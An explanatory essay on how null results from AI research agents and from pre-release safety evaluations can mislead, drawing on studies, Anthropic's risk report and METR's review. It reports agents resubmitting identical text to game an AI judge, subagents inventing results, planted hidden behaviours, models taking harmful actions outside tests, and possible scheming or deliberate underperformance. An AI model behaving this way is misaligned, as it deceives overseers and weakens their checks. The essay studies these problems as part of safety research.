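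Part of the agent's claim needed no experiment. According to Nguyen's review, the paper also said that a detector cannot detect a change in the relationship between the columns and the labels if the columns look the same. This can be proved with a short argument. Without labels, the new rows look the same as they would if nothing had changed, so any alarm based on them is no better than a guess. The agent could have reported this part as proven impossible and the rest as an open question.

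An AI reviewer within the run noted in the final review that a null result for six hand-designed statistics does not establish that there is no advantage. But the reviews mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A person would have had to read past the caveats to see that the agents had not run a stronger experiment.

The paper claimed one success, a simpler alarm that used only the model's predictions and beat two published detectors. The alarm scored 0.76 at telling harmful changes from harmless ones when the changes were artificial, but only 0.60 when they were real, and guessing would score 0.5. The agent also wrote its own version of one of the published detectors, although the original code was public, so the alarm may have beaten a weak copy of it.

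### A second question and a second model

The other paper tested whether researchers can describe a language model's personality as a position in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights. The agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It had aimed to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behavior, but dropped this claim after an early test gave a null result. It then used much more computing power to repeat its negative finding on models with 3 to 14 billion weights and on a second model family.

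Repeating the finding on more models does not help if the training data are at fault. David Africa, one of the original authors, gave the paper 2 out of 6 and complained that the agent had picked its traits by hand and trained on small datasets with little justification. Africa thought the datasets were largely why the agent failed to produce harmful behavior, which is difficult even with good data. Running the same code on a dataset known to cause such behavior would have shown whether the experiment could detect it.

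Africa did find one of the null results interesting. Training a model on only the style of a misaligned model, without the harmful content, did not make the trained model act harmfully. But the same doubt about the data applies to this result.

To check whether the software around the model caused the problem, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's program for running agents. This agent spent its whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of the money trying out hypotheses and had little left when it began to test a candidate on a larger scale. It too reported a negative finding from experiments that were too small, although it did find a dataset with a real change. The first agent had left most of its money unspent and this one ran out early, so a larger budget alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

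The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. The most important limit for negative results is that the agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no answer yet. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards its universal claim. It is unknown how often agents would overclaim if they were allowed not to submit a paper.

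The agents reported their failures openly, dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and provided code to reproduce every result. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the main agent caught all five. In the TabPFN run, a test on a second model briefly seemed to reverse the negative finding, until the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Nguyen called the paper's honesty commendable but gave it the lowest score. Honest reporting doesn't make weak experiments stronger evidence, but it does let a checker see what the agent tried.

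### A method that did nothing on a production model

Agents do much better when a single score measures success. In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the labels for training a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had the models judge which of two chatbot replies was better. They measured success by the performance gap recovered,

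PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the teacher is the weak model, the student is the strong model trained with the teacher's help, and the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 per cent, the ceiling is 80 and the student reaches 75, the PGR is 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The agents searched for 800 hours in total, about seven times as long as two people working eight hours a day for a week. They could also submit answers to the test set without limit, and some tried many random seeds and kept the luckiest.

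The agents' score is therefore probably too high, but their success was not all luck. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, twice the human baseline. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse.

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration raised the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, but the more detailed technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. If the technical post is right, nobody has reported how the method that scored 0.97 performs on a production model.

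The tested method treats the teacher's labels as evidence that may be wrong. It measures how much the strong model prefers one reply to the other, then combines this with the teacher's label. Suppose the teacher picks reply A and is right 70 per cent of the time. If the strong model has no preference, the probability that A is better stays at 70 per cent and the label doesn't change. If the strong model favors B by nine to one, that probability falls to 21 per cent and the method changes the label to B.

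On the production data, the measured preferences were too weak for the method to correct the labels much. The null result therefore provides little evidence about whether better labels would have improved Sonnet 4.

Wen and colleagues suspect that their elicitation (the prompting, tools and training used to bring out what a model can do) was at fault. They had the model choose between A and B with a single token, without letting it reason first, and did not measure the probability it gave to longer answers. A checker could compare these formats on a few hundred labeled pairs without training anything, and repeat the expensive experiment only if one gave a stronger signal. Correcting some of the labels by hand would provide a positive control. If that did not improve the trained model, no method of this kind could have shown a benefit in the experiment.

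A less favorable explanation is that the agents exploited features of the models and datasets they worked with, which may be missing elsewhere. Anthropic warns that agents tend to do this. The test covered only one method and one scoring format, which is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Some methods invented by agents carry over to larger models. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods against ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The methods they selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. A null result on one production model is therefore no reason to expect that agents' methods generally fail at scale.

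### Cheaper labor at the same price for compute

Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. This could make checks on small models much cheaper. In the earlier cost example, such a check took $470 of computing and $4,000 of a researcher's time over ten days. If an agent did the same work in 80 hours, its time would cost $320, and the total would fall from $4,470 to $790. For the language model in that example, computing alone cost $11.75 million, so replacing the researcher would barely reduce the total.

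The example assumes the agent works as fast as a person and needs no supervision. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could do most of the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Agents should therefore be most useful for checks that take few runs but a lot of engineering, such as building a positive control in unfamiliar code. They can also launch runs with different seeds and search over settings overnight.

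Being able to test ideas with little human labor doesn't guarantee each one a fair trial. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, implemented each one and trained it with three seeds. The ideas covered seven of the study's ten kinds of bad behavior. For three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven.

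These zeros are weak evidence against the ideas. The people who proposed them had no chance to improve them after seeing a result, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150. The scoring was also harsh, because Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the gains together. An idea that greatly improved four tests but left the fifth unchanged would score zero, the same as one that did nothing. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents, and it is not a sound basis for deciding which of the 30 ideas to abandon.

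### More failures than people can review

In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, a British organization, describes giving research tasks to groups of four to six Claude agents. Each run lasts about 16 hours and produces a couple of hundred reports. If a person needed half an hour for each, reading 200 would take two and a half working weeks. The reports are also full of jargon the agents made up.

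*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes a similar experience in theoretical work. The two researchers, at Purdue University, set groups of agents to work in five areas of optimization and physical science. Within weeks the agents had produced more than the two could review. The researchers estimate that a full review would take months, and they found no major scientific error in the part they checked. Some of the results were proofs that a program could verify step by step. No program can verify in this way that a training method doesn't work, so a backlog of failed experiments is harder to review.

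Most failures never reach a reviewer. An agent tries an idea, sees a poor score and moves on, leaving an entry in a log. That entry could be as misleading as the one left by the agent that ran out of memory and attributed the failure to its method. Wen and colleagues found that ideas using reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, but they think such ideas might work on more capable ones. A log that recorded only "reinforcement learning failed" would omit the most important condition, which is that the models were small.

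Wen and colleagues point out that a search program guided only by scores might abandon a whole direction because training became unstable once. An agent that reads the training logs can find the cause, change the settings and try again. They saw this advantage repeatedly during development but did not test it at full scale.

People can misread the logs as well. In one of Arcadia Impact's runs, the researcher in charge reported that all the agents had done valuable work, overlooking one that had submitted near-identical entries more than ten times in the hope of a lucky score. In another, the researcher dismissed the whole run, although some agents had spent part of it collecting new evidence. The team found both mistakes by interrupting copies of the agents' conversations and asking the agents what they were trying to do. The agents could lie, so the team doesn't rely on their answers alone.

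Peer review is also a limited safeguard. In 2025 the company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at ICLR, another machine learning conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the company withdrew it as agreed in advance. That paper reported a negative result, in which a training penalty meant to help networks combine familiar parts in new ways brought no improvement. Sakana AI later found citation errors in it, including one that credited the LSTM network to the wrong author. That mistake does not affect the experiment, but the episode shows that reviewers can approve an agent's negative result without rerunning it. Kirgis and colleagues add that a developer can submit many such papers and mention only the ones that pass, although Sakana AI disclosed all three.

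Reviewing a random sample is more realistic than reading everything. Suppose a run discards 200 ideas and a checker retests a random 20. If none of the 20 works, the checker can be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 14 per cent of the ideas were wrongly discarded, provided the retests are reliable. An agent's log suits such sampling because it includes the dull failures, which are missing from the published ones that people choose to retest. Twenty thorough retests would still take a lot of compute, so this is mainly practical for small models.

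A log is more useful if the agent describes each experiment before running it. In Chen and colleagues' system, the agent writes a short paper with the method, data and settings but no results. The system then freezes the text, and a second AI model checks that the code matches it. The agent cannot rewrite its plan to suit the outcome, and anyone who checks the result later knows exactly what failed. But both models are Claude Opus 4.8, so the second may overlook the same mistakes as the first.

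### When a rerun repeats the mistake

Arcadia Impact's team expected its runs to unfold very differently, but two reruns were similar to the originals. In one task, the agents had to plant a hidden behavior in a model so that later training would not remove it. They reached the top score almost immediately, so they invented harder tests for themselves. A second group, with one fewer agent, did the same and tried equivalent strategies.

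The other task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had spread among AI safety researchers. An AI judge scored the post. The agents noticed that identical text could get very different scores, so they repeatedly resubmitted the same text in the hope of a better one. The team reran the task with Claude Opus 4.8 in place of another Claude model, Fable 5, and the new agents also resubmitted identical text. Both groups independently searched the code of the same testing framework and calculated what share of its changes Claude had written.

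Two reruns are a small sample, and neither tested whether agents repeat a mistaken null result. But if agents tend to make the same choices, a second failure adds much less evidence than it seems to. In the earlier example, a method had an even chance of working, the code disabled it one time in five, and a single failure left a one in six chance that the method works. If a second agent also fails and its mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, that chance falls to one in 26. If the second agent would repeat the first one's mistake four times in five, it falls only to about one in seven.

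This problem affects the agents' choices, such as which settings to try and which dataset to use. Ordinary repeat runs with new seeds still measure random variation properly. The problem also matters for safety research. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that systematic, undetected errors could produce misleading safety assessments even if no agent intends to deceive.

Using a model from another company should help, but may not be enough. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all the failings that Kirgis and colleagues had seen in Claude Opus 4.8, including experiments that were too small. Both models had to write a paper and had almost the same instructions, so the similarity may come from the task as much as from the models.

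A checker can also vary what the agents start with. When Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different vague direction, such as reweighting the data, the agents kept exploring a range of approaches and scored higher. Without those directions, they quickly converged on a few ideas. But Chen and colleagues found no relationship between the variety of ideas and the final score. This disagreement matters less for a negative result, because someone claiming that nothing works needs to have covered as many approaches as possible, whereas someone looking for one good method can stop once they find it.

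Another option is to ask the second agent to make the method succeed rather than repeat the failure. A working configuration is easy for others to check, and if the agent tries hard and fails, that is more informative than a copy of the original experiment. Agents told to raise a score sometimes cheat, so someone else should confirm any success with new seeds and test data that the agent has never seen.

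### Shared records of failed attempts

If every agent starts without a record of earlier failures, many will waste time on the same dead ends. Wang (2026), in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, proposes a shared bank of failures. After each failed attempt, a separate agent reads the code and output, then briefly records whether the implementation or the method was at fault, how widely the failure applies, and what to try next. Before its next experiment, a research agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

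Wang tested the records on 38 scientific programming tasks. The counts below follow from the reported percentages.

| What the agent received before its last attempt | Tasks solved out of 38 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 12 |
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 12 |
| One record of one failed attempt | 14 |
| Raw code and error messages from earlier attempts, over three rounds | 17 |
| One record summarizing three failed attempts | 18 |

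The gains are small. Attempts given one record solved two more tasks than fresh attempts without it, and attempts given a summary of three failures solved one more than attempts given the raw messages. The summary was shorter than the raw messages, but producing and using it took about 101,000 tokens per task, compared with 56,000 for the raw messages. The records therefore save computation only when several later attempts use them.

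Wang also built a bank of 43 negative and 15 positive records from simulations of waves and fluids, then gave agents three new problems. The agents solved none without the bank, one with only the positive records, and all three with only the negative ones. On a different system of equations, agents solved two of four problems with the bank and none without it. These results are promising, but they come from only seven problems and could easily change in a larger test.

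One of the programming tasks shows how omitting the cause of a failure could make a useful record false. An agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It tried three versions of a neural network, and each ran out of time on an ordinary processor. The record listed slow computation as the cause and a simple linear regression as the alternative, which passed. If the record had been only "neural networks fail on this task", a later agent with a faster processor might not have tried a neural network, even though one could have worked well.

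One finding in the bank did not carry over from one kind of wave to another. Simulations of this kind often need artificial smoothing to stay stable. The record gave an amount that was safe for smooth waves but about 13 orders of magnitude too small for a wave with a steep front. An agent working on a steep front avoided using that amount because another record warned against it. The first record was accurate, but it would have misled the agent without that warning.

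Wang's main comparisons measure how much the records help but don't measure the harm a wrong record does, which could be large. Suppose ten teams each try a method that works, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing the benefit through its own mistakes. If the teams work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If the first team instead records its result in a shared bank, and the other nine skip the method whenever that result is a failure, the chance rises to 20 per cent.

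If the nine later teams ignored the bank, they would repeat every genuine failure. If each team instead disregards a record 10 per cent of the time, the chance of losing the working method falls from 20 to about 9 per cent, with 0.9 repeated attempts on average. This works only if the later teams' mistakes are independent. If all ten teams use the same model, the retries may fail for the same reason as the first attempt, leaving several records of one mistake in the bank. Each record should therefore name the model that ran the experiment, along with its settings, scale and positive controls.

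## What if the claim that a model is safe is itself a null result?

Before a company releases an AI model, it usually tests whether the model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. A reassuring outcome is a null result, because the testers looked for a hazard and did not find one. As with the image team's result, the testers may have run too few trials or used faulty code, but a mistake about safety has different consequences.

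### Two kinds of error

If researchers wrongly conclude that a safety technique fails, they lose a useful tool, though someone else can still pick it up later, as happened with debate. If they wrongly conclude that a hazard is absent, a company may release a harmful model, and the harm may be the first sign of the mistake. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts this with nineteenth-century physics, where belief in the ether lasted for decades until later experiments and theory corrected it. A company that releases a dangerous model may not get the same chance to learn from its error.

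The earlier rule for deciding whether a check is worth running still works if we replace the value of an abandoned method with the harm from a bad release. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a result is wrong, and a further check would catch half of such errors. The check is worth up to 5 training runs if the mistake would lose the equivalent of 1,000 runs, and up to 5,000 if it would lead to a release that does damage equivalent to a million.

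The equivalence margin also has to be stricter. A difference of half a percentage point may not matter for accuracy, but it would matter if it meant one extra disaster in every 200 attempts. By the same calculation as for failed configurations, ruling out a rate of one harmful act in 1,000 conversations takes about 3,000 tests without a harmful act, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. The test conversations also have to resemble real ones.

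Schuirmann's reversal of the burden of proof suits this situation well. If testers start by assuming the hazard exists, they won't clear a model on the basis of a study too small to find anything.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a test in which participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon, and outside experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and the threshold for stricter safeguards was 2.8 times that, or 70 per cent. People who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63 per cent, give or take 13, which is below the threshold but with uncertainty that extends past it. People who used the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 per cent, give or take 11, much further below the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards and Sonnet 4 the lighter ones, which fits a cautious reading of these numbers.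 It did not repeat the trial for its newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, which also has the stricter safeguards.

Strict margins will sometimes hold back a harmless model that people would have found useful, so a company needs to estimate the possible harm before it can decide how strict to be.

### Showing that a model cannot do something

Claiming that a model lacks an ability is like claiming that a training method does not work. The claim about the model covers every prompt, set of tools and number of attempts, but the testers have tried only some of these. Their result depends on elicitation, the work of bringing out what the model can do, just as the image team's result depended on tuning.

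The number of attempts alone can change a test's result. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, a single attempt will probably make it look incapable. But someone who can recognize a correct answer can keep trying, with a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in ten attempts and a 92 per cent chance in fifty.

Anthropic has left out basic steps of this kind. In October 2024, it admitted that some of its evaluations had not let the model make several attempts and keep the best, or had not prompted it to reason in writing before answering. The admission appears in the public log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing severe risks (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much ability, and it began to track such gaps. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months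 to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation.

Evaluators can strengthen a negative finding by giving the model better prompts, more attempts, and tools for running code or checking its work. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on solved examples of the task. Failure after fine-tuning is stronger evidence of inability than failure after prompting alone, but success is ambiguous because the examples may have taught the model something new.

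These efforts also need a positive control. An evaluator could take a model known to have the ability and train it to use that ability only when the prompt contains a password. A second team would then try to bring out the ability without the password. If the team failed, its failure to find the same ability in another model would mean little. If it succeeded, Collins's objection to substitute signals would still apply, since an ability locked by a password may be easier to recover than one that nobody has learned to prompt for. Any finding that a model lacks an ability is also weaker if the model underperforms on purpose.

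Even a thorough finding can become outdated without any change to the model. Users may discover better prompts after its release, or connect it to tools that did not exist when the evaluators tested it.

### Do language models help beginners in a biology laboratory?

Elicitation also depends on the user. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Both groups worked on five tasks for eight weeks without human guidance. The main outcome was completing the three tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human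 cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 people without them (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant, but the estimate was very imprecise. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6 per cent, the rate with them could be from about 2 to 17 per cent.

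Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. They calculate that the trial had only about 36 per cent power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which here is a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent. Reaching 80 per cent power would have required about 315 people per group, four times as many as the trial had, by the usual approximation for a one-sided test.

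Ruling out such a rise could take an even larger trial. If the models multiply the success rate by 1.4, they do not double the odds, but a trial would need about 900 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of showing this. A trial of that size would use about 270,000 hours of participants' time in the laboratory, compared with about 23,000 in the original trial.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model to get more from the data. They estimated that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions hold, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that interval. (Its upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence, since the two describe different quantities.) By this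 estimate, there is about an 85 per cent chance that the language models help at least a little.

Other measurements also suggest that language models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of participants succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, a significant difference. Participants with language models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The trial could apparently detect a benefit where enough people succeeded, so its null result on the core sequence is only weak evidence that no benefit exists.

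The pooled estimate makes an average gain of more than about 2.6 times per task unlikely, at least for beginners like these using models from mid-2025. A doubling would not be surprising, though, and that is large enough to matter for a dangerous skill.

The participants may also have got less from the models than they could have. They had four hours of training in using them, and 40 per cent never uploaded a picture for analysis. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which hampered the DNA task. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so encouraging more use would probably not have been enough. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate.

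The trial's result is an even poorer guide to newer models. A model that reliably chose the right DNA sequences would remove one of the main obstacles, and the upper limit of 2.6 would not apply to it. The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4 was available when the trial began, and the company had introduced Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared.

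### A verdict of very low risk that rested on a survey

Anthropic's February report also rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could advance weapons, or AI itself, faster than anyone could adapt. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating such work, and its evidence focused on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company.

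Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, the model scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold for ruling this out. On most tasks in another set, it scored at or near the maximum. The main evidence that it fell short was therefore a survey of 16 technical staff. According to Anthropic, none of them believed that the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

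METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, found that the evidence in this part of the report did not adequately support the conclusion. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 40 per cent and someone who put it at zero would have given the same answer, although a 40 per cent chance is far from a very low risk.

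Five of the 16 had initially given a different answer. Anthropic questioned only those five again, and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 who thought it unlikely and one unknown. This kind of one-sided checking misled Einstein and de Haas, and METR warned that following up only the worrying answers could bias this result too, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

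The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. It opened with a statement to staff that their responses would help rule the threshold in or out, and it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubts, based on its own randomized trials with software developers, that people can judge how much AI affects their work.

Even a perfect survey would have left gaps in the argument. A model could run all the experiments while people chose the direction of research, which might speed up progress dramatically without full automation. Anthropic had also used AI research as an early indicator for other fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably reasonable but wanted an explicit argument for it.

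METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that the model had automated research in a dangerous field. METR expected Anthropic to respond to the review by correcting the count of survey answers and specifying that the question assumed only "modest" improvements to the software around the model, so it wrote a second version of the review that assumed these changes. Its main objections to the survey and the argument remained, because better wording could not resolve them.

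The absence of publicly reported problems is another null result, and its value depends on whether anyone would have noticed one. In an earlier review of the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work, METR (2026) acknowledged that weeks of public use without major incidents had made it more confident.

Later events showed how long a problem can go unnoticed. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, concerns incidents in which the company's models took harmful actions outside a test environment. The earliest happened in April 2026, and Anthropic did not detect it for about three months. The company began reviewing its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

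The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological weapons work did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Anthropic's February report, published while the filters were off there, counted them among the safeguards behind its rating of very low, but not negligible, risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

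By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for harm from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. In a later document about its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

### Ten clean tests with one shared flaw

Companies rarely rely on a single test. Several clean results are much more convincing than one if the tests would miss problems for unrelated reasons. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that this condition may not hold when AI agents do much of the safety research.

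In the paper's hypothetical example, agents write ten studies, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). If all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how models behave, they could all be wrong. Agents may share such errors because they have the same weights and training data. Human reviewers also share blind spots, and research projects reuse one another's methods and assumptions. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors are likely to be ones that reviewers miss. In Arcadia Impact's reruns, agents independently made many of the same choices, which is consistent with the concern about shared errors.

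Checking the studies in pairs may miss the problem, because a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The pattern can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

This is an argument about what could happen, and the paper does not measure how closely the errors of real agents are related. A simple calculation shows why the answer matters. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has a dangerous problem. Each test misses a real problem half the time and never raises a false alarm. Let w be the probability of a flaw that blinds all the tests at once. If there is a problem, the probability that n tests all come back clean is

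L = w + (1 − w)/2ⁿ,

and after n clean tests the probability that the model has the problem is L/(1 + L). The table compares independent tests (w = 0) with tests that have a 20 per cent chance of a shared flaw (w = 0.2).

| Clean tests | Chance of a problem, independent tests | Chance of a problem, 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
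| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

After ten clean tests, the chance of a problem is 0.1 per cent if the tests are independent, but about 17 per cent if they may share a flaw. Another ten tests of the same kind would barely lower the 17 per cent figure. Even a 1 per cent chance of a shared flaw would leave a 1.1 per cent chance of a problem after ten clean tests, about eleven times the figure for independent tests.

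The clean results are also a reason to suspect the tests. In this example, they raise the probability that the tests share a flaw from 20 to 33 per cent, because tests with the flaw always come back clean and working tests often do not.

### What varied methods and outside checkers add

Using different methods, such as questioning the model directly and examining its internal activity, limits how much damage one flaw can do. Suppose the ten tests are split evenly between two unrelated methods, and each method has its own 20 per cent chance of a flaw that makes all its tests miss a problem. Ten clean results then leave about a 5 per cent chance of a problem, compared with 17 per cent if all ten tests share one method. With five methods and two tests each, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

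An outside checker can help for the same reason. If someone with independent methods and the same 50 per cent miss rate ran one more test and found nothing, the chance of a problem would fall from 17 to 9 per cent, which no number of extra tests with the original methods could achieve.

Planting a problem is another way to check for the shared flaw. If the original tests detect the planted problem, they have no flaw that would have hidden it. But if half of the possible flaws would hide a real problem and not the planted one, detecting the planted problem would reduce the chance of a real problem only to about 10 per cent.

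Varied methods take more work, since each needs its own software, elicitation and positive controls. They can also produce more false alarms, which the example left out. If each of ten independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of flagging a harmless model, the chance that at least one will do so is about 40 per cent. Someone then has to investigate, and may be tempted to explain away a real warning along with the false ones.

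*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers reducing the work by basing the safety assessment on a few key studies. The connections between a few studies are easier to understand, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its judgment about which ones matter. The paper also suggests asking agents to condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, to test how much information the new studies kept.

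Outside reviews take time and depend on the company's cooperation. METR began its official review of the automated research section in early March 2026 and published it in May. The review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. METR used confidential material from Anthropic, which could veto publication but did not, and which removed nothing. METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. An outsider who relies on the company's data, or analyzes it with the same AI models, can also repeat the company's mistakes.

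METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reviewed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, assessing the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. A joint review can expose differences between companies, but if every company relied on the same reviewer, a flaw in the reviewer's methods would affect them all.

As with other checks, whoever pays for an outside review gets only part of the benefit. In the ten-test example, one more independent test has about an 8 per cent chance of catching a real problem. If a harmful release would do a million runs' worth of damage, the test is worth about 84,000 runs to society. For a company that would bear 1 per cent of the damage, it is worth only about 840 runs, which may be less than the company would lose from the delay.

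One remedy is to let someone other than the company's management order the review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's rules have allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, that the Trust had not requested an outside review of that edition.
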